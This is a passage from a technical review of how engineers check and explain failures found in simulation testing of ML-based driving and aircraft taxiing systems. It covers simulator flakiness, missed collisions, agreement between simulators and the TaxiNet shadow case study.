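A simulator that starts from the same random seed should give the same result every time. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several reasons why common simulators don't: physics calculations, image rendering, and concurrency, where several processes run at once and may finish in a different order each time. Sorokin and colleagues add the timing of messages between the simulator and the driving system. At 20 frames a second, an image that arrives one frame late is 50 milliseconds old, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second has moved a metre in that time. In a closed loop, a small difference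 like this can grow.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) found, as Sorokin and colleagues report, that flakiness is quite common in simulated driving tests. They call a test "hard flaky" if its verdict, and not just the car's path, changes between repeats.

Published rates of flaky tests vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, tested scenarios in two driving simulators, CARLA and MetaDrive. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), they found that a third of the CARLA scenarios were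 potentially flaky because of unintended randomness in the simulator. In MetaDrive, they counted only 3 flaky scenarios in 1,000. A reviewer therefore has to measure the rate on the simulator in use rather than rely on one from another study.

Even a low rate of flaky scenarios can cause problems, because they may make up a much larger share of the failing runs than of all runs. Suppose that out of 1,000 scenarios, 20 always fail, 30 (3%) fail half the time, and the rest always pass. Running each scenario once gives, on average, 20 + 15 = 35 failing runs, of which 15 (43%) are flaky.

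How many repeats does a reviewer need? If a scenario fails with probability $q$ each time, and the repeats are independent, the chance that $n$ repeats all fail is $q^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one pass, the reviewer needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln q}.$$

| Chance that a single run fails | Chance that five repeats all fail | Repeats needed for a 95% chance of a pass |
|---|---|---|
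| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 80% | 33% | 14 |
| 90% | 59% | 29 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |

Five repeats are enough to expose a scenario that fails only about half the time. Running many more is rarely worthwhile if the aim is only to discard false alarms, since a scenario that fails nine times out of ten is hardly a false alarm. Sorokin and colleagues re-ran each selected failure five times and counted it as valid only if it failed every time. Under this strict rule, a scenario that fails 90% of the time has a 41% chance of being discarded.

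The 2022 test-selection study discarded every flaky scenario when it built its dataset, but it would be better to record how often each one fails. A car that leaves the road in two repeats out of five may be near the limit of what it can handle, and on a real road small differences in timing would also decide the outcome. Anyone who later tests a suspected cause also needs the failure rate, because a scenario that passes one run in ten will sometimes pass after a change that had no effect.

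The robustness score gives some idea of which runs need the most repeats. Before their main experiment, Sorokin and colleagues drove each system ten times on each of 16 roads in each simulator. The car's largest deviation from the lane centre varied by less than 0.7 metres. They counted a deviation of more than 2.2 metres as a failure, so a run that reached 2.3 metres could easily pass next time. Searches for runs with scores near zero, like the glancing cases that Tuncali and colleagues wanted, will therefore tend to return the runs most likely to switch between pass and fail when repeated.

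### Defects in the simulator

A failure that repeats perfectly can still come from a bug in the simulator. *DriveFuzz* (2022) describes a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of altered tests, which found 33 new bugs while testing two driving systems in the CARLA simulator. Three of those bugs were in CARLA itself. That is reason enough to check the simulator, but a reviewer can't infer from it what share of failures the simulator causes, because one bug can cause many failing runs or very few.

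The collision detector is an obvious place to start, because many failure criteria depend on it. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *ICSFuzz*, searched for collisions that CARLA's detector misses. They worked as follows:

1. Start from a scenario that is certain to end in a collision, such as a car driving at 20 metres per second into the back of one driving at 10.
2. Change the distance, speed or angle of the collision in small steps, and run each version.
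3. Use the simulator's own record of where everything is to check whether the box around the car overlaps the box around the other object.
4. If the boxes overlap by more than a threshold and the detector reports nothing, count a missed collision.

In 36 hours, this method found 473 missed collisions, which the researchers sorted into ten types. DriveFuzz, which starts from runs without a collision, found 12 in the same time with the same check added. CARLA's developers confirmed all the cases.

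Many of the missed collisions were grazes. When a pedestrian was crossing in front of the car, the detector missed fewer than 3% of collisions near the middle of the car's front, but 27% at the most extreme angle on one side and 40% on the other. Other missed collisions were severe, including a type in which the car struck a bicycle squarely from behind and sent it flying. Because the search was designed to find misses, these percentages are a poor estimate of how often the detector would fail in an ordinary test campaign.

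A run with a missed collision counts as a pass, so testers need to apply the check in step 3 to every run, not only the failing ones. This adds almost no work, and a tester who already uses a distance-based robustness score has most of what the check requires.

Fu and colleagues did not look for the opposite error, in which the detector reports a collision that never happened. The same comparison would find cases where the detector reports contact while the boxes are well apart. When the two signals disagree, someone should watch the recording before deciding which is right. The box around a cyclist contains a lot of empty space, so it can overlap another box slightly when nothing has touched.

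### Scenarios no road would produce, and crashes the car could not prevent

A simulator can work correctly and still test the car on something unrealistic. *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) describes speed bumps in BeamNG, another driving simulator, that have sharp edges where real ones are rounded. These bumps damage the car even at reasonable speeds, so the failures they cause come from a problem with the bumps.

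Generated roads can be just as unrealistic. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) accept a generated road if its start and end differ, it fits inside a square of fixed size, and it doesn't cross itself. None of these rules excludes bends sharper than a road engineer would build. One example road in the study by Sorokin and colleagues is 70 metres long and has three bends, the tightest with a curvature of 0.24. They define curvature as one divided by the radius, so if the unit is the metre, the radius is about 4 metres. Bends that tight occur in multi-storey car parks, but hardly ever on two-lane roads.

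An implausible trigger can still point to a real weakness. In the taxiing simulation, unrealistic brightness changes led the researchers to the gaps between the painted dashes, which are real. A reviewer who suspects a similar case should look for a realistic condition with the same effect before discarding the failure.

When a simulation includes other traffic, a collision may not be the test car's fault. *BehAVExplor* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2023) searched for violations by Baidu Apollo by changing the routes and speeds of the surrounding vehicles. It counts a collision whenever the distance between the test car and any other vehicle reaches zero, regardless of which was moving or which drove into the other. A scripted vehicle that follows preset positions and speeds may be unable to brake, so it could run into the back of a test car that had stopped correctly, and the rule would still count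 a failure. The study also requires the car to reach its destination, so a car that waits safely behind a blocked lane would break that rule. The 16 distinct violations that the search found are therefore not necessarily 16 faults in Apollo.

For each collision with another road user, the reviewer can check who entered whose path and how much time the test car then had to react. The safe-gap formula of Humeniuk and colleagues automates this check for cut-ins. The required deceleration, which the truck study used, can make a crash look unavoidable when the vehicle only reacted late, perhaps because its perception network was slow to detect the hazard. The reviewer should therefore measure the available time from when the hazard became visible in the simulation, which the simulator can report, rather than from when the car detected it.

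A test car that is hit from behind can still be at fault. If it brakes hard because its detector misclassified a shadow as a vehicle, it may well cause a rear-end collision. A filter that removes every rear-end crash would discard this failure, even though the ML component caused it.

Doppelganger testing replaces scripted traffic with cars that each run their own copy of the driving software under test. When two of these cars collide, at least one copy has probably done something wrong, unless the starting positions made the collision unavoidable. This resolves many disputes about whether the software is to blame, but it takes far more computing and tests the software only against cars that drive the way it does.

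### Trying a second simulator

A failure caused by a quirk of one simulator may disappear in another. Simulators do give different results for the same system. On the 70-metre road described above, the same lane-keeping system stayed in its lane in Udacity, an open-source simulator, but left it in BeamNG and in Donkey, a simulator of a small self-driving car. Biagiola and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, gave inconsistent safety violations for the same pedestrian-detection system.

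**Digital siblings** are two general-purpose simulators that a tester uses together. Biagiola and colleagues paired BeamNG with Udacity. They searched for difficult roads in each simulator separately, then ran each simulator's roads in the other. They grouped the roads by number of bends and sharpest curvature, and calculated how often the car failed in each group. Finally, they multiplied the two failure rates:

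$$p=p_1\times p_2.$$

If the car always fails on one kind of road in one simulator and never in the other, the product is zero and the failure is discarded. This happened with a group of roads that had three bends and a curvature of 0.25, which caused failures in Udacity but not in BeamNG. The car also handled these roads in Donkey, the simulator used as the reference. The researchers treated Donkey as a digital twin, a detailed software copy of one particular vehicle, in this case a real electric car at 1:16 scale.

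The researchers tested three lane-keeping networks, each in two versions. One version drove on ordinary simulator images, and the other on images that a second network had altered to look like photographs. The table gives the correlation between the failure rates in each simulator and those in the twin, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

| Network and images | BeamNG | Udacity | Both combined |
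|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, simulated | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 |
| Epoch, simulated | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 |
| Dave-2, photo-like | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 |
| Chauffeur, photo-like | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 |
| Epoch, photo-like | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 |

The pair did better than either simulator alone in four of the six cases, but the gain is small. The average correlation across all six is 0.55 for the pair, 0.54 for BeamNG and 0.47 for Udacity. When the researchers used the car's distance from the lane centre to predict failures in the twin, the better single simulator usually correlated more strongly than the pair. The best argument for using both simulators is that it protects a tester from relying on the worse one, since a tester normally has no twin and so can't tell which is better.

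**Simulator ensembles** apply the same idea during the search. MultiSim, a method by Sorokin and colleagues, runs every road in two simulators and favours roads on which the car does badly in both, by a similar amount. The researchers then re-ran a sample of the failures in a third simulator that the search had not used. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in a single simulator.

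Most of the gap between 70% and 47% may come from how the researchers counted failures. A failure from a single-simulator search had to recur in both of the other simulators, while a MultiSim failure had already occurred in two and had to recur only in the third. Suppose each simulator independently reproduces 70% of the failures tested in it. Then 70% of the failures from a two-simulator search would survive, but only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of those from a single-simulator search, even if the two searches were equally good. The comparison with digital siblings is fairer because failures from both methods were checked in one remaining simulator, and the difference there is five percentage points. MultiSim also found up to 3.4 times as many valid failures as digital siblings did.

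Results vary widely around these averages. The third simulator confirmed 99% of the failures that BeamNG and Donkey agreed on for Dave-2, but only 25% for TCP, a driving system that steers partly by a planned path. For TCP, the best pair was BeamNG and Udacity, at 80%. A tester would have to find out which pair works for their system, but a tester with only two simulators has no third one to check against.

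Agreement is also weaker evidence if the simulators share an error, and there are several ways in which they could:

- Udacity and Donkey both run on the Unity game engine and treat cars as rigid bodies. BeamNG uses a different engine and lets car bodies deform.
- The researchers deliberately made the scene look alike in all three, with an asphalt road on green grass in sunny weather. If real low sun or worn paint would change the result, all three simulators miss it.
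- Every simulator receives the same road. If the bend is too tight for any real road, the car may fail in all of them, and the failure will count as valid.

Sorokin and colleagues did not measure how often simulators go wrong together. The digital-siblings method multiplies failure rates, which assumes that the simulators' results are independent. Shared errors would make that assumption false.

Requiring simulators to agree can also discard a real failure, if only one of them models tyres or body movement well enough to reproduce it. A failure that occurs in only one simulator should therefore move down the list but stay on it. Only tests on real vehicles can establish which simulator was right.

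### Whether people agree with the verdict

Birchler and colleagues compared people's sense of safety with the results of the usual automatic rule for lane-keeping tests, which fails a run if the car leaves its lane. The rule has obvious gaps. In one of their examples, a car in CARLA runs a red light but passes the test because it stays in its lane.

Fifty people took part, mostly from academic computer science. They watched simulated drives in BeamNG and then in CARLA, first on an ordinary screen, then through a virtual-reality headset from outside the car, and then through the headset from the driver's seat. In each view, they saw a warm-up drive, a drive on a clear road and a drive with obstacles. They rated the safety of the last two drives from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). In CARLA, they also took some drives where they could control the car's speed with a keyboard.

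Participants rated the passing runs as safer than the failing ones, so the rule generally matched their judgement. Obstacles made a large difference to the ratings of failing runs ($p = 3.5 \times 10^{-16}$) but no significant difference to those of passing runs. Participants' comments suggest this may be because the car left the road and hit something in several of the failing runs. The rule treats drifting onto empty grass and crashing into an obstacle as the same failure, but people judge them differently. That difference is worth recording because it can help a reviewer decide which failures to explain first.

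Virtual reality made no significant difference ($p = 0.16$), and the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the slight difference. According to the text, people with headsets felt a little less safe, but there were more "very unsafe" ratings without them. A larger study might find an effect, but on this evidence a testing team has little reason to buy headsets for its reviewers.

People felt safer when they could control the speed ($p = 0.013$), so a reviewer's judgment of danger may depend on how the team presents the run as well as on what the car does. But the drives with speed control came after the others in CARLA, so participants may have felt safer because they had already watched the car for some time. The drive with obstacles also always followed the one without. The study used only three generated roads, one of them for the warm-up, so it is better evidence of how people vary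 than of how often the rule is wrong.

Participants rated how safe a drive felt, not whether the failure was real. Specialists may be better at judging whether a failure is real, but according to the 2022 test-selection study, their verdicts depend heavily on experience and can also be subjective. One safeguard is to have two reviewers judge each doubtful run separately and a third settle any disagreement. Birchler and colleagues did this when they sorted participants' comments about realism, and it would work equally well for deciding which failures to keep.

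## Manual review, worked through on an aircraft taxiing system

Once a tester has set aside the false alarms, someone has to explain the failures that remain. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) is one of the few published accounts that follow this work from the first search to a repaired network. A team from Berkeley and Boeing tested TaxiNet, a simple Boeing prototype that uses a camera and a neural network to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway. Boeing did not intend to deploy TaxiNet, so readers can infer little about aircraft in service from its failure rates. The study is useful mainly because it sets out the reviewers' reasoning at each step.

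### The search

From each picture taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing, the network estimates how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline and how many degrees its heading is off. A hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. The X-Plane flight simulator rendered the pictures and simulated the aircraft's motion, so the tests were closed-loop.

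The team varied six scenario parameters:

- the starting distance along the runway, up to 2,000 metres
- the starting distance from the centreline, up to 8 metres on either side
- the starting heading, up to 30 degrees off
- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm
- the type of cloud, with six options from clear to stormy
- the amount of rain

Boeing's requirement was that the aircraft should always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Because many runs started farther away than that, the researchers gave the aircraft ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres, and it then had to stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds. If $e(t)$ is the distance from the centreline at time $t$, the usual rules for "eventually" and "always" give the robustness score

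$$\rho=\max_{0\le t\le 10}\;\min_{t\le s\le 30}\bigl(1.5-|e(s)|\bigr)=\min_{10\le s\le 30}\bigl(1.5-|e(s)|\bigr).$$

The two expressions are equal because a later starting time only removes moments from the minimum, which cannot lower it, so $t=10$ always gives the highest value. An aircraft whose greatest distance from the centreline in the last 20 seconds is 4 metres scores −2.5.

The researchers simulated more than 4,000 randomly chosen runs. The aircraft met the requirement in 55% of them and left the runway entirely in 9.1%. The researchers had chosen the ranges so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline in time, which means every failure was avoidable. But they noted that the percentages did not explain why TaxiNet failed.

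The Berkeley researchers started without knowing which images Boeing had used to train TaxiNet, so they couldn't use known gaps in the training data to predict where it would fail. After they had drawn their first conclusions, Boeing told them how it had trained the network. They then trained their own copy and repeated all the experiments, with qualitatively the same results. The published figures come from this second round.

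### From plots to a shadow

The testing software stored each run as one row of a table, with the six parameters and the score. About 1,800 rows were failures. The reviewers plotted the score against the parameters and looked for patterns, rather than studying the failures one at a time. Their toolkit, VerifAI, also included automatic clustering, but with only six parameters they didn't need it.

Distance along the runway made little difference, except for runs that started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres. In those runs the aircraft veered right off the runway, with scores around −30. The reviewers found on a map of the airport that another runway crossed this one at about 1,450 metres. The simulator's pictures showed that the centreline and the edge markings were obscured at the crossing.

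TaxiNet met the requirement in almost every late-morning run but consistently failed in the early morning, which the reviewers attributed to dim light. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus cloud than under a clear sky, which fits this explanation.

At 2 pm the effect of cloud was reversed, and TaxiNet did worse under a clear sky. Dim light couldn't explain this because the pictures were bright and sharp, and neither could too much light, because TaxiNet did very well at noon, the brightest time of day. The reviewers compared pictures from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow came into view shortly after noon and moved across the picture during the afternoon. The shadow was much fainter under cloud.

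| Conditions | Aircraft's shadow in the picture | Tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Noon, clear sky | not yet in view | very good |
| 2 pm, clear sky | strong | poor |
| 2 pm, dark stratus cloud | faint | much better |

To test the idea, the team wrote a new scenario with a clear sky and a fixed starting position, and varied only the time of day. They ran it once as usual and once with shadows switched off in the simulator. The score fluctuated strongly during the afternoon in the usual run, and these fluctuations disappeared when shadows were off.

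This is good evidence that shadows were a root cause, because the two experiments differed in only one respect. The switch removed every shadow, not just the aircraft's, but an open runway probably has few others. The evidence for the other two explanations is weaker. Dim light and hidden markings both fit the plots and pictures, but the team didn't report testing them by brightening the early-morning scene or repainting the lines across the intersection. Early-morning light also comes from a different direction, which might matter too.

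The reviewers also had to find out which component was at fault. They took the failing scenarios and ran them again with the aircraft's true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time. The controller could therefore do its job when it had correct information, and the failures came from the network's errors. (A more tolerant controller might still have prevented some of them.)

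### What retraining fixed

The team then retrained the network on new images drawn from the same six-parameter scenario, with its wide mix of positions, times and weather, keeping the number of images and the training settings the same. In a second version, they spread the samples more evenly over the range of conditions. In a third, they took half of the training images from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, which includes the intersection, and another 35% from the first 400 metres, where the retrained network also had trouble.

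| Version of the network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Varied images | 82% | 3.9% |
| Varied images, evenly spread | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images of the intersection and runway start | 86% | 0.5% |

When trained on varied images, TaxiNet performed consistently throughout the day and under every type of cloud. Since the number of images and the training settings hadn't changed, the original training images were probably the underlying problem. The shadow failure therefore has causes at three levels: the shadow in the environment, the network at the component level, and probably a lack of variety in the training data.

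The intersection was harder to fix. The network trained on evenly spread images still failed there. With the extra images, the aircraft rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it typically strayed several metres from the centreline. The network trained with those images also did worse than the other retrained versions over the rest of the runway. This isn't surprising, because the stretch from 400 to 1,200 metres now supplied only 10% of the training images instead of 40%.

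A more obvious repair, adding images only from around the intersection, made the network worse. The team took the first retrained network, which met the requirement in 82% of runs, and trained it further with 20% more images. Success fell to 73% when all the extra images came from around the intersection, but rose to 85% when they came from the full range of conditions. The reviewers had correctly identified where the network failed, but they couldn't tell from that how many images of the place to add. Even the best version failed in 14% of runs, which the researchers called clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

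### Later work on TaxiNet

Other groups have since looked for TaxiNet's failures more systematically. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, divided the position across the runway, the position along it and the heading into 101 steps each, giving just over a million combinations. They fed the network the simulated picture for each combination and used the resulting steering commands to calculate every starting point from which a simulated Cessna would end up 10 metres or more from the centreline. They repeated the calculation with perfect perception, so any extra failures in the first calculation had to come from the network.

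Most of the extra failures began near the edges of the runway. To find out why, the researchers looked at pictures from those positions, much as the Berkeley team had done. When the aircraft was near the edge and pointing away from the centre, the camera captured only a small part of the runway.

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a detector trained to recognise pictures likely to lead to failure. It flagged pictures taken near the runway's edge and pictures in which TaxiNet mistook other runway markings for the centreline. Runways tend to have more markings near their ends, which may be why the Berkeley team's retrained network had trouble in the first 400 metres, though the 2020 study did not test this. A version of the detector trained on the size of TaxiNet's errors was less useful, because large errors did not reliably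 lead to system-level failures.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* that a search like the one in 2020 can find failures but can't guarantee there are no more. They tried to calculate the probability that TaxiNet would leave the taxiway. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities based on 11,108 labelled pictures. For example, 7,035 of the pictures had a true heading in the first of three classes, and the network put 4,748 (67.5%) in the right class. They also added a check that rejected pictures on which the network was more likely to be wrong. When a picture failed the check, the system took another, and it gave up after a set number of failures in a row. About 82% of the pictures passed.

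Like the truck study's noise model, this one draws a new error at every step. But a shadow stays in view for many pictures in a row, so the real errors would probably repeat, and the calculated risk may be too low. Taking another picture wouldn't help much, because the shadow would still be there.

Small taxiing networks remain standard test problems for methods that try to prove properties of neural networks. Both *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) include one.

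### Why people had to look

"Shadow" was not one of the six parameters. Whether a shadow appears in the picture, and how dark it is, depends on the time of day and cloud cover together. A program that analysed only the table could have found that the system performed badly on clear afternoons. But someone had to look at the pictures to identify the shadow as the cause, because glare, contrast and the angle of the sun also differ on clear afternoons, and the table has no data to distinguish these effects.

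The intersection is a similar case. After the first retraining, the team ran an automatic search that gradually shifts its samples towards failures. After about 1,200 runs, it was choosing starting points between 1,400 and 1,600 metres 79% of the time. The search found the right place without help, but the team could tell only from the map and the pictures that it was an intersection.

The testers could have made "shadow" a parameter from the start only if they had already suspected that shadows mattered. They did suspect tyre marks, and at first they included parameters for a tyre mark on the runway, but they removed them because the mark's effect turned out to be negligible.

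A good objection to the manual review is that the first retraining fixed the shadow problem without using the explanation, just by adding variety to the training data. A developer who wanted only a better score could have skipped the review and retrained straight away, which may often be a sensible first step when simulated images are easy to produce. But the first retraining did not fix the failure at the intersection, and the targeted retraining depended on knowing where that failure was. An explanation also helps with checks outside the simulator. Once engineers know that the shadow matters, they can photograph a real runway on a clear afternoon and see whether the wing camera captures the same shadow.

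The argument supports examining the pictures and using outside knowledge. In 2020 the reviewers had to do this themselves, but software can now do part of it.

### A procedure for reviewing failures

The TaxiNet team did not present their work as a general procedure, but most of it carries over to other systems. A reviewer could work in this order:

1. Run a sample of the failures again with true values in place of the ML component's output. If they now pass, study what the component received. If they still fail, look at the planner or controller. The TaxiNet paper describes this step last, but doing it first avoids studying pictures for a fault that lies elsewhere.
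2. Plot the score against each parameter, and then against pairs of parameters.
3. Find a failing run and a passing run that are as alike as possible, and compare what the component received in each.
4. Consult information that is not in the simulator's table, such as maps, the position of the sun, where the camera is mounted and how the developers collected the training data.
5. Write down a suspected cause and what should happen if it is right.
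6. Look for evidence against it: runs that pass although the suspected cause is present, and runs that fail without it.
7. Test the prediction in the simulator, and then go back to the failures that are still unexplained.

Step 3 resembles Kepner-Tregoe analysis, a method from the 1960s in which an investigator compares where and when a problem occurred with where and when it could have occurred but didn't. For TaxiNet, the most useful comparisons were noon under a clear sky and 2 pm under cloud, because each differed from the failing case in only one parameter.

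A suspected cause has to be specific enough that a test could show it to be wrong. "TaxiNet is unreliable in the afternoon" only restates the plot. "Shadows cause TaxiNet's errors" is better but doesn't predict which runs should change. A testable version is "Under a clear sky between 2 and 3 pm, the aircraft's shadow in the image causes the network to misestimate the aircraft's position, and with shadows switched off the aircraft will stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline." If the aircraft still strays with shadows off, the reviewer has to drop or revise the explanation.

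*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) sets similar rules for language models that investigate faults in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Every explanation has to contain one falsifiable statement, its supporting evidence, its predictions and at least one entry for evidence against it, even if that entry only says that none was found. The models also have to check that the explanation is physically possible, for example that an obstacle was within range of the sensors. Human reviewers could write their explanations in the same form.

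Reviewers should also keep enough information for someone else to repeat the work. *Bug2Scenario* (2026), which describes a way to generate variations of a known failure, starts from a record with four parts: the scenario, the rule that the run broke, the trace of what the vehicle did, and the evidence about the cause. It is worth adding the versions of the simulator and the network, the random seed, and how often the failure recurs when the run is repeated. A record for the shadow failure might look like this:

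| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | clear sky, between 2 and 3 pm, fixed starting position |
| Rule broken | more than 1.5 m from the centreline after the first 10 seconds |
| Timeline | when the network's estimate went wrong, when the aircraft began to drift, when it broke the rule |
| Observations | good tracking at noon under a clear sky; much better tracking at 2 pm under dark cloud |
| Suspected cause | the aircraft's shadow (environment) makes the network misjudge position (component) |
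| Prediction | the afternoon fluctuations disappear with shadows off |
| Evidence against | any clear-afternoon runs that passed with the shadow in full view |
| Result | the fluctuations disappeared |
| Still open | whether it happens at other starting positions and with a real camera |

The timeline should have its own entry because it can be useful even when the explanation is wrong. Two Volvo engineers rated the language models' timelines for 12 incidents. For eight of them, both engineers judged that the timeline at least narrowed the search to the right area. For two of those eight, neither engineer accepted any of the proposed explanations.

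### How long review takes

There is little direct evidence on how quickly people explain failing simulator runs. In *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) report that an experienced researcher on their team commonly needed half a day or even a whole day to understand a single driving trace, even with a mature visualisation tool. This is the most specific figure available, but it is a remark about one team rather than a measurement, and the team was arguing for an automatic tool. Shaw and colleagues also write that even experienced developers need substantial time to follow one trace, but they cite the same paper.

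The figure is plausible, though, because the modules in Baidu Apollo, which Wan and colleagues used, can exchange more than 100 messages a second, and a single planning message can contain over a thousand numbers. At half a day per failure, one person would need 150 working days to review the 300 stress-testing failures from the truck study, and about four years to review TaxiNet's roughly 1,800. Reviewers therefore have to look for patterns across many runs and study only a few in detail.

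Surveys of industry practice do not fill the gap. For *An investigation into the state-of-the-practice autonomous driving testing* (2021), Lou, Deng and colleagues interviewed ten developers and surveyed another 100. About 87% of the survey respondents used simulation. One interviewee described recording data by hand and comparing it "one by one", but this was for road tests. The study does not report how long a review takes.

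### How often reviewers are right, and how far they agree

The best evidence on the accuracy of manual review comes from a study of ordinary photographs. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to explain the errors of a network that detects objects such as trains and giraffes. Each student looked at 12 groups of 20 images and described the kind of picture on which the network did badly. The researchers then found other images that fitted each description and measured the network's accuracy on them. A description counted as correct if this accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for that type of object in general.

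Of the 136 descriptions that the researchers could check, 51% were correct. The figure was 61% for groups of errors that software had put together and 35% for random groups. Three students saw each group. All three gave the same explanation for only a quarter of the software's groups, and each gave a different explanation for 30%.

Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images in one of the software's groups were correct 60% of the time, almost the same as the average, so a convincing pattern was no guide to whether an explanation was right. This is probably because the software selects images with many errors. A reviewer who sees a shadow in 80% of failing runs has no evidence that it causes failures if 80% of passing runs also contain one. Johnson and colleagues suggest tools that show people counter-evidence, which for a simulator would mean passing runs that contain the suspected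 cause.

Engineers who know their system may well do better than these students, who couldn't look at further images or test their ideas. But experience doesn't guarantee agreement. In the Volvo study, the two engineers, who worked on the truck's driving software, each judged the same 36 explanations, three for each incident. They could see the actual repair and had written definitions for every rating. One engineer accepted at least one explanation for nine of the 12 incidents, and the other for only four. They gave the same rating 31% of the time. Their agreement score was 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

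Much of this gap arose because one engineer was stricter than the other. The stricter engineer never accepted an explanation that the other had rejected, and in eight incidents both agreed that at least one explanation identified the right part of the system. Reviewers could probably narrow the gap by rating a few examples together first. However, these engineers already knew the answer, unlike someone reviewing a new failure. The study also covers only 12 incidents, mostly ordinary software faults.

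None of these studies measured how often people correctly explain the failures of an ML component in a simulator. This is a serious gap because so much of the process depends on those explanations being correct. Until someone measures this, a team should treat one reviewer's explanation as a suggestion, have a second reviewer work without seeing it, and test both reviewers' explanations.

### Common mistakes

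Reviewers who stop at the first plausible explanation can miss a cause. If the TaxiNet reviewers had accepted dim light as the cause, they would have explained the early-morning failures but missed the shadow. Wan and colleagues make a similar point about the Tempe crash. An outside description alone left open whether the software had failed to detect the pedestrian, predicted her path wrongly, planned too aggressively or sent a faulty command to the car. Only the internal data ruled out some of these possibilities.

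In one of the Volvo incidents, a truck stopped at the edge of a forbidden drop at a ramp, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the drop. The person who reported the fault had noticed the truck briefly exceeding its speed limit and blamed the speed control. The real cause was that the software searched for dangerous terrain only below a certain speed, so the brief excess turned the search off and the software did not detect the edge. A single language model that read the report followed the reporter's theory in all three of its explanations. In a system with several models, one that had seen the observation about speed but not the theory found the real cause.

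This is one incident involving a language model, so it doesn't show how often people make the same mistake. Reviewers also shouldn't discard a reporter's theory. In another incident, the theory led to an explanation that both engineers gave the highest rating, and none of the models working without the theory found it. Seegers and colleagues therefore give most of the models only a description of what happened and use one to check the theory.

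**Missing an interaction between two factors.** Suppose that a system passes the following shares of its runs, with equal numbers of runs in each cell:

| | Clear sky | Dark cloud | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 am | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 pm | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A reviewer who plotted the results by time alone, or by cloud type alone, would conclude that neither mattered. The TaxiNet team noticed the reversal because they plotted a separate curve over the day for each cloud type. Six parameters give only 15 pairs to plot, but the 16 parameters in the pedestrian scenario that Tuncali and colleagues studied give 120. Even plotting every pair would not reliably reveal a failure that occurs only when three factors combine.

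Two faults inside the system can also combine. Wan and colleagues assume that each violation has a single faulty component, and argue that two independent faults would very rarely coincide. If a car drives 18,000 miles without driver intervention, they reason, the chance that a given bug appears in any one mile is below one in 18,000, and the chance that two bugs appear together is that number squared. But this applies only if the faults are unrelated and the driving is ordinary. A search for failures is designed to find rare combinations, and one fault often matters only because of another. At Tempe, for example, either a steadier classification of the pedestrian or a tracker that kept her past positions might have prevented the crash. A reviewer who has found one fault should therefore still check whether the failure also needed a second.

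## Software that groups and describes failures for the reviewer

A reviewer who needs half a day to understand one failing run cannot study thousands. Software can group similar failures so that the reviewer looks at only a few from each group, and some programs also try to describe what the failures have in common. The truck study's eigenfailures summarised whole runs by their sensor errors. Most other published methods work on single camera images that a neural network got wrong, so they deal with component failures rather than crashes.

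### Grouping failing images

HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs, or deep neural networks) is a method from the University of Luxembourg. It groups failing images according to which neurons, the small computing units inside a network, contributed most to the wrong answer. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, describe how it works:

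1. Run each failing image through the network and record how strongly every neuron responds.
2. Work backwards from the output, layer by layer, and divide the credit for the answer among the neurons. The table of these relevance scores for one layer is a heatmap.
3. For every pair of failing images, calculate the distance between their heatmaps.
4. Start with each image in its own cluster and keep merging similar clusters. Choose the number of clusters beyond which splitting them further no longer makes them much tighter.
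5. Repeat this for every layer of the network, and keep the clusters from the layer where they are tightest.
6. Show an engineer a few images from each cluster.

If $A$ and $B$ are the heatmaps of two images, the distance in step 3 is

$$d(A,B)=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij}-B_{ij}\right)^2}.$$

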